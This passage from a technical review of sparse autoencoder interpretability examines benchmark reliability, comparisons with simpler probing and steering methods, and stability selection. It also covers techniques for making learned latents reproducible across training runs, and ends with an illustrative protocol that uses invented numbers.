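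Even when the spurious correlation removal test used 10 latents, a perfect set of features scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, so a poor score on this test is weak evidence against an autoencoder. With 500 latents, both ablation tests also gave lower scores as training on Gemma-2-2B progressed. Probing is more reliable, but its scores soon approach the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

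The most reliable test was a newer version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but it did not reliably separate similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each, and on many of the tests a different variant scored best with each seed.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Real features should be useful, but simpler methods often work better. Chanin cites three such results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on autoencoder latents did worse than plain logistic regression, including when data were scarce or labels were noisy. AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, found that steering with autoencoder latents was less effective than prompting or than steering with the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported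 disappointing results on a safety-related probing task and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though the company released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

One reply is that the winning classifiers start with labelled examples of a chosen concept, while an autoencoder has to find concepts without labels. Logistic regression also won on *SynthSAEBench*, where the features exist by construction, so losing to it doesn't show there are no features to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in how researchers design and train autoencoders. This is a defence of the idea that models have sparse features, but it gives less reason to trust the latents that current autoencoders produce.

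Another reply is that a human concept may correspond to several features. Suppose a model has separate features for capital L and lowercase l, and latents are tested on detecting words that start with either. If half the positive examples are of each kind, a perfect latent for capital L detects half of them with no false positives. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, its accuracy is 75%. Adding a perfect lowercase latent raises this to 100%. A latent for a real feature can therefore score lower than a classifier trained directly on the combined concept.

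This reply is weaker for steering, where a user wants to change the model's behaviour and can combine as many latents as necessary. Prompting steers models better than autoencoders do, but it doesn't need a correct dictionary, so the autoencoders' features could still be real.

### What an intervention can show

Researchers can intervene on a latent by changing its activation while the language model is running and measuring how the output changes. This can rule out latents that correlate with the real cause of an output without causing it themselves. If changing a latent affects the output much more than an equally large change in a random direction, the model probably uses something along that latent's direction.

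However, the model may use only part of the direction. Suppose an output depends only on feature A, and a latent points halfway between A and a perpendicular feature B. Increasing the latent's activation by 1 adds 0.71 of A, so steering works. It also adds 0.71 of B, which a researcher will miss unless they test an output that depends on B. The absorbing latent for "short" was similar, because its effect on the first-letter answer came from the part that pointed along "starts with S".

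RAVEL checks for side effects, but only among the attributes on its list. It also trains a mask that selects which latents to replace, so a successful edit is evidence about the selected group. No single latent in the group has to represent "country" by itself, which may be how soft-frozen autoencoders can score as well as fully trained ones.

It is also hard to interpret a result where removing a latent has little effect. If two latents carry the same information, removing either one alone may change little, even if the model needs that information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents had little effect on GPT-2's average prediction error, but a latent that rarely fires could matter a great deal on its few tokens and hardly change the average. Measuring the effect only where the latent is active would be a better test.

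### Concepts that need more than one direction

All these tests are harder to interpret if a concept isn't a single direction. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 11 p.m. is close to midnight. Four latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at once. Rotating all four by the same angle gives another dictionary that does the same. If all times are equally common, every rotation also has the same average L1 norm, so neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty favours one dictionary over another.

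A larger and sparser dictionary could instead divide the circle among 12 latents spaced 30 degrees apart, with only one active at a time. Every point would then be within 15 degrees of a latent, which could capture at least 93% of the point's squared length. Each latent would seem to represent a particular hour. An explanation such as "late afternoon" might score well, and steering with the latent might work, even though the model has no separate feature for that hour.

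*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) addresses this problem. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or surface. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that a multidimensional concept can have several equally valid dictionaries, so runs with different seeds should be expected to disagree.

The usual seed test can miss this disagreement. In the four-latent example, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of some latent, so its cosine with that latent is at least 0.71 and it counts as a match. In three dimensions, the equivalent dictionary has six latents, two in opposite directions along each of three perpendicular axes. A direction midway between three perpendicular latents has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it counts as unmatched. The same kind of arbitrary choice can therefore look stable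 or unstable depending on the number of dimensions.

A circle is different from a plane that contains several separate features, like the one in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic example. They found a way to partly recover such features. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the original latents did.

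If a concept really is a circle, the remainders should spread around the ring instead of forming clusters, so the same procedure might help distinguish the two cases. But the researchers had to know how many features were in the plane, and the autoencoder had already identified the other features in their data almost perfectly. Neither condition holds for a language model.

For a circular concept such as the hour of the day, it makes more sense to test the latents as a group. Researchers could check whether different runs find the same plane, and whether moving the activation around the circle changes the model's answer smoothly from one hour to the next.

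## Methods that make the features more reproducible

Researchers can combine the results of many runs or change the training so that separate runs produce more similar features. The first approach is older, and it comes with a guarantee when the candidates are a fixed list of variables.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a procedure that works with any method for selecting variables. It runs the method about 100 times, each time on a new random half of the data. A variable counts as stable if the method selects it in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs, for example 90%.

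Let $p$ be the number of candidates, $q$ the average number picked per half, and $V$ the number of irrelevant variables that end up counting as stable. Under two assumptions, the expected value of $V$ is limited:

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

The bound comes from splitting the data into two disjoint halves. If the method does no worse than random guessing, it picks a given irrelevant variable with probability at most $q/p$ on one half, and at most $(q/p)^2$ on both. If it picks a variable in a share $\pi$ of all halves, it must pick that variable in both halves of at least a share $2\pi - 1$ of the splits. An irrelevant variable is therefore stable with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$, and summing over at most $p$ such variables gives the bound.

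With 1,000 candidates and 28 picks per half, an irrelevant variable has a 2.8% chance of being picked on one half and about a 0.08% chance of being picked on both. With a threshold of 90%, the expected number of false selections is at most 0.98.

Besides doing no worse than guessing, the method must treat all the irrelevant variables alike, which real data rarely ensure. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) points out that *Variable selection with error control* (2011) gives a version of the guarantee that needs neither assumption. This version limits how many of the stable variables are ones the method would rarely pick on a random half of the data. It covers the method's consistency but not which variables are relevant.

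Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin B2 production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so any link between the shuffled genes and the vitamin was due to chance. With a penalty chosen by cross-validation, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six intact genes above every shuffled one, and all six when the penalties also varied at random.

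Random penalties help where the lasso makes the same mistake on every half. In the earlier example, an irrelevant third predictor equals $0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2$ plus noise, and the lasso selects it however much data there is. Suppose each run randomly sets each predictor's penalty to $\lambda$ or $2\lambda$ with equal probability. The third predictor is then selected only if 0.6 times the sum of the other two penalties exceeds its own. This always happens when its penalty is $\lambda$, but when its penalty is $2\lambda$, it happens only if both of the others are also $2\lambda$. Its selection frequency therefore falls from 100% to 62.5%, well below the threshold.

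### Why the bound doesn't cover learned latents

Gene 17 is the same gene in every run, but the numbering of latents is arbitrary in each autoencoder, so researchers have to match latents across runs using a similarity cut-off. Because a latent can point in any direction, $p$ has no clear value. A latent that mixes two real features is neither relevant nor irrelevant. Runs that differ only in their seed share all their data, so the step that multiplies the probabilities for two separate halves also fails. Training each run on a different half would fix only this last problem.

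TetrisCNN's branches keep their identity from run to run, but there are only five. With three selected and a threshold of 90%, the bound allows 2.25 of the three to be false selections. The branches also have unequal penalties, so training doesn't treat the irrelevant ones alike.

### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues applied a similar idea to autoencoders, but without the guarantee. They pooled the decoder directions from several seeds and dropped any direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They then built a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions that recurred most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

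The new autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. A dictionary built from the least recurrent directions did worse than an autoencoder trained from a random start for the same short time. The main drawback is having to train the source autoencoders, although a modest number was enough.

The benchmark results were mixed. The one-latent probing score rose from 0.656 to 0.673, a smaller difference than the roughly 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for comparing two single runs. The average score for automatic explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while the scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell slightly. Pooling also keeps any mixture of features that every run learns.

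Gerasimov and colleagues also gave more weight to reconstruction error in directions where the activations vary little. This made the latents more stable but substantially reduced explained variance.

### Signed activations and a better-conditioned dictionary

TopK autoencoders normally allow only positive activations, so they often learn pairs of latents that point in opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues allowed negative activations too and kept the $k$ largest in absolute value, so one latent can replace such a pair. Their identifiable autoencoder adds a penalty on the eigenvalue score from their near-uniqueness theorem. This penalty makes directions more nearly perpendicular when they are likely to be active together. A further version replaces the one-pass encoder with a five-step encoder.

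These are their results on Pythia-160M. For two runs on the same input, the last column gives the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Squared error | Mean matched cosine | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed, with the new penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
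| Signed, with the penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Signed activations account for the whole gain in agreement, but they increase reconstruction error by about 7%. The penalty improved the eigenvalue score but reduced agreement on Pythia. On the vision model DINOv2, it raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

The gains were much larger on synthetic data. In the harder of two settings, the mean matched cosine between runs rose from 0.633 for TopK to 0.932 for the full design. But the true activations in those data had random signs, which suits signed latents. If a language model uses opposite directions for two unrelated features, a signed latent will merge them, possibly in every run.

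### Directions tied to the data

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) restricted each decoder direction to a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. To reduce computation, they averaged over 32,000 cluster centres instead of the full dataset. They also let each direction depart slightly from its average. On DINOv2, the mean matched cosine was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK, with almost the same explained variance. The dictionary's coherence rose from 0.73 to 0.97, which weakens the case that the code is unique.

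The agreement seems to come from the starting point. Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) point out that every run starts with its directions on the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries agree perfectly before training begins. They separated the effects of the shared start and the restriction. The table gives the average distance between matched directions (1 minus their cosine), so lower values mean more agreement.

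| Design | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary TopK runs stayed closer together than archetypal ones when they shared a start. With random starts on Pythia, the average distance to the nearest direction in the other run fell to about 0.17 for TopK after 50 million tokens, but only to about 0.35 for the archetypal design. These tests covered one class of images and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings, so the archetypal restriction may still help elsewhere.

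Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with measuring agreement by cosine similarity. If activations have a large mean, directions near that mean all look similar. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine between the cluster centres for Pythia from 0.36 to 0.002.

Fel and colleagues have separate evidence that their latents correspond to something real. They made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20 and measured how accurately the best latent for each object detected whether it was present. On DINOv2, their latents averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. If all the objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the set, so the gap is larger than it looks. Brzozowski and Chung don't say whether the method has such benefits.

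### Constraints on the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a squared penalty on the weights to the TopK loss. It also uses tied initialisation, in which the decoder starts as the transpose of the encoder, so each latent initially writes in the direction it reads. This doesn't make the runs similar before training, because the starting directions still differ between seeds.

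On Pythia-70M, the share of living latents that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 at $k = 40$. The number of recurring latents therefore rose less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar features, but they didn't test this.

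They also added latents' decoder directions to the model's activations and asked another language model whether the generated text had moved towards the expected concept. It did in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without. However, 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised autoencoder had no valid explanation, so the researchers left them out. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate to 8%.

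In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) fix the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder weight vectors at 1 throughout training. If an input is $s$ times a latent's decoder vector, that latent's encoder then computes exactly $s$, apart from the biases. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this constraint improved reconstruction at most settings and nearly eliminated dead latents, without adding a hyperparameter to tune. On Gemma, runs with different seeds also agreed more closely, though some of that improvement may come from having fewer dead latents.

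### Ordered latents

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends the nested dictionaries of Matryoshka autoencoders. It gives the latents a fixed order by training the first latent to reconstruct the input on its own, then the first two together, and so on. The matching ignores order, so the order itself can't raise the mean matched cosine, and any gain must come from better directions.

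They tested the method on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time:

| Design | Mean matched cosine between runs | Mean matched cosine with the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues present a proof that, under certain conditions, the best ordered dictionary is exactly the true one. This seems too strong, because the first latent has to reconstruct the input by itself and can lower its error by tilting slightly towards other features, as in hedging. The tilt barely changes the full dictionary's loss, because the full dictionary's error is zero at the true directions and grows only with the square of the tilt. The true dictionary therefore generally isn't the best one under the overall loss, although it may be close.

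On Gemma-2-2B, the early latents were more stable than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, but the later latents and the dictionary as a whole were less stable. Training also takes more compute, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

In another test, Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on two different text collections from the same seed. The latents came out in almost the same order, and matched latents had a mean cosine similarity of 0.8. The researchers suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their shared starting point.

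### From agreement to truth

Two runs with the same seed, data and settings produce the same dictionary, whether or not its latents are real features. Agreement between runs is evidence that a latent is real only if an artefact would have been less likely than a real feature to recur.

Suppose half of all latents are real and half are artefacts. If real latents recur in 90% of other runs and artefacts in 10%, a latent that recurs in a second run has a 90% chance of being real. If the runs share a seed, both kinds always recur, and the chance stays at 50%. Now suppose a new constraint raises the two rates to 95% and 80%. The runs agree much more, but a latent that recurs in a second run has only a 54% chance of being real.

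A constraint adds evidence only if the data could have contradicted it. In TetrisCNN, for example, if a single-spin branch survives only when it has the lowest penalty, its survival is weak evidence about the magnet. If it also survived with the highest penalty, the data would have to support it strongly.

For autoencoders, Brzozowski and Chung recommend starting the runs from different dictionaries and plotting the distance between them throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, something other than the starting point is making the runs converge. If it is zero from the beginning, the plot provides no evidence.

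Runs with different starting points can still converge on the same artefact, as with hedging. In the ordered-latent experiment, TopK runs agreed with one another better than they matched the true features, so they shared some of their errors. They also agreed with one another more than Matryoshka runs did, although the Matryoshka runs matched the true features slightly better.

### A reporting protocol for three descriptors

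A small bottleneck with named candidates allows more thorough checks. Suppose a researcher trains such a bottleneck on 20 candidate descriptors to distinguish two phases, and it reaches 94% accuracy using three of them, A, B and C. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the checks can separate descriptors that look equally good at first.

| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds that keep it, out of 20 on the full data | 20 | 20 | 20 |
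| Refits that keep it, out of 100 on random halves | 100 | 96 | 58 |
| Survives a tenfold rise in its own penalty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Near-best sets that include it, out of 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy change with its value fixed at the average | −24 points | −16 points | −12 points |
| Accuracy change after retraining without it | −14 points | −6 points | 0 |
| Refits that keep it for a second task, out of 100 | 100 | 12 | 57 |
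| Accuracy change on shifted data with its value fixed | −20 points | +12 points | −9 points |

The 20 seeds all use the same data, so they can't show whether C was selected because of chance patterns in the sample. To measure selection frequency, the researcher refits the network on each half of 50 random splits, with a new seed each time. In 41 of the 100 refits, the network keeps a fourth descriptor, D, instead of C. The researcher should list the full set that each run keeps, because averages would hide this swap. If snapshots from the same day share measurement errors, they should all go into the same half. With three descriptors per refit and a selection threshold of 90%, the stability selection bound limits the expected number of false selections to 0.56, if its assumptions hold.

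In a penalty sweep, the researcher varies the overall penalty strength by a factor of at least 100, runs several seeds at each value, and reports the accuracy and the surviving descriptors for each run. Raising one descriptor's penalty at a time then shows which choices depend on the penalties. Here, D replaces C when C's penalty is raised. The activations need a fixed scale throughout, so that the model can't lower the penalty by shrinking them and enlarging later weights to compensate.

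**Equally accurate alternatives.** Twenty descriptors give 1,140 possible sets of three, few enough to train a small classifier on each. With 2,000 test snapshots, the standard error of a 94% accuracy is about half a percentage point, so sets within one point of the best are hard to tell apart. Three sets fall within that range, each combining A and B with C, D or a fifth descriptor, E. E's penalty was ten times higher, so no refit selected it, and the selection frequencies alone would not have revealed the set that contains it.

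Fixing C at its average value in the trained network lowers performance by 12 points, so the network relies on C. Retraining without C doesn't lower performance, because D or E replaces it. The task therefore doesn't require C. Reporting only the first result would make C look essential to the task.

Before training on a second task, such as predicting a control setting, the researcher should write down which descriptors ought to matter for it. B mostly drops out on the second task. This counts against B only if the physics implied that B should matter for both tasks, since TetrisCNN also selected different branches for different laser settings.

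**Shifted data.** The most useful new data are those in which a relationship that held in training no longer holds. For the XY magnet, these would be snapshots from the sudden version of the experiment, where the checkerboard vanishes without XY order appearing. In the invented example, accuracy falls from 94% to 73% on such data, and fixing B at its average raises it to 85%. Relying on B was therefore reducing the network's accuracy on these data, even though nearly every refit had selected B.

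The researcher could then report A as the best-supported descriptor, B as a reproducible predictor that fails when conditions change, and C as one of three interchangeable options. But if the variable that really distinguishes the phases isn't among the 20 candidates, even A may only be its closest substitute.
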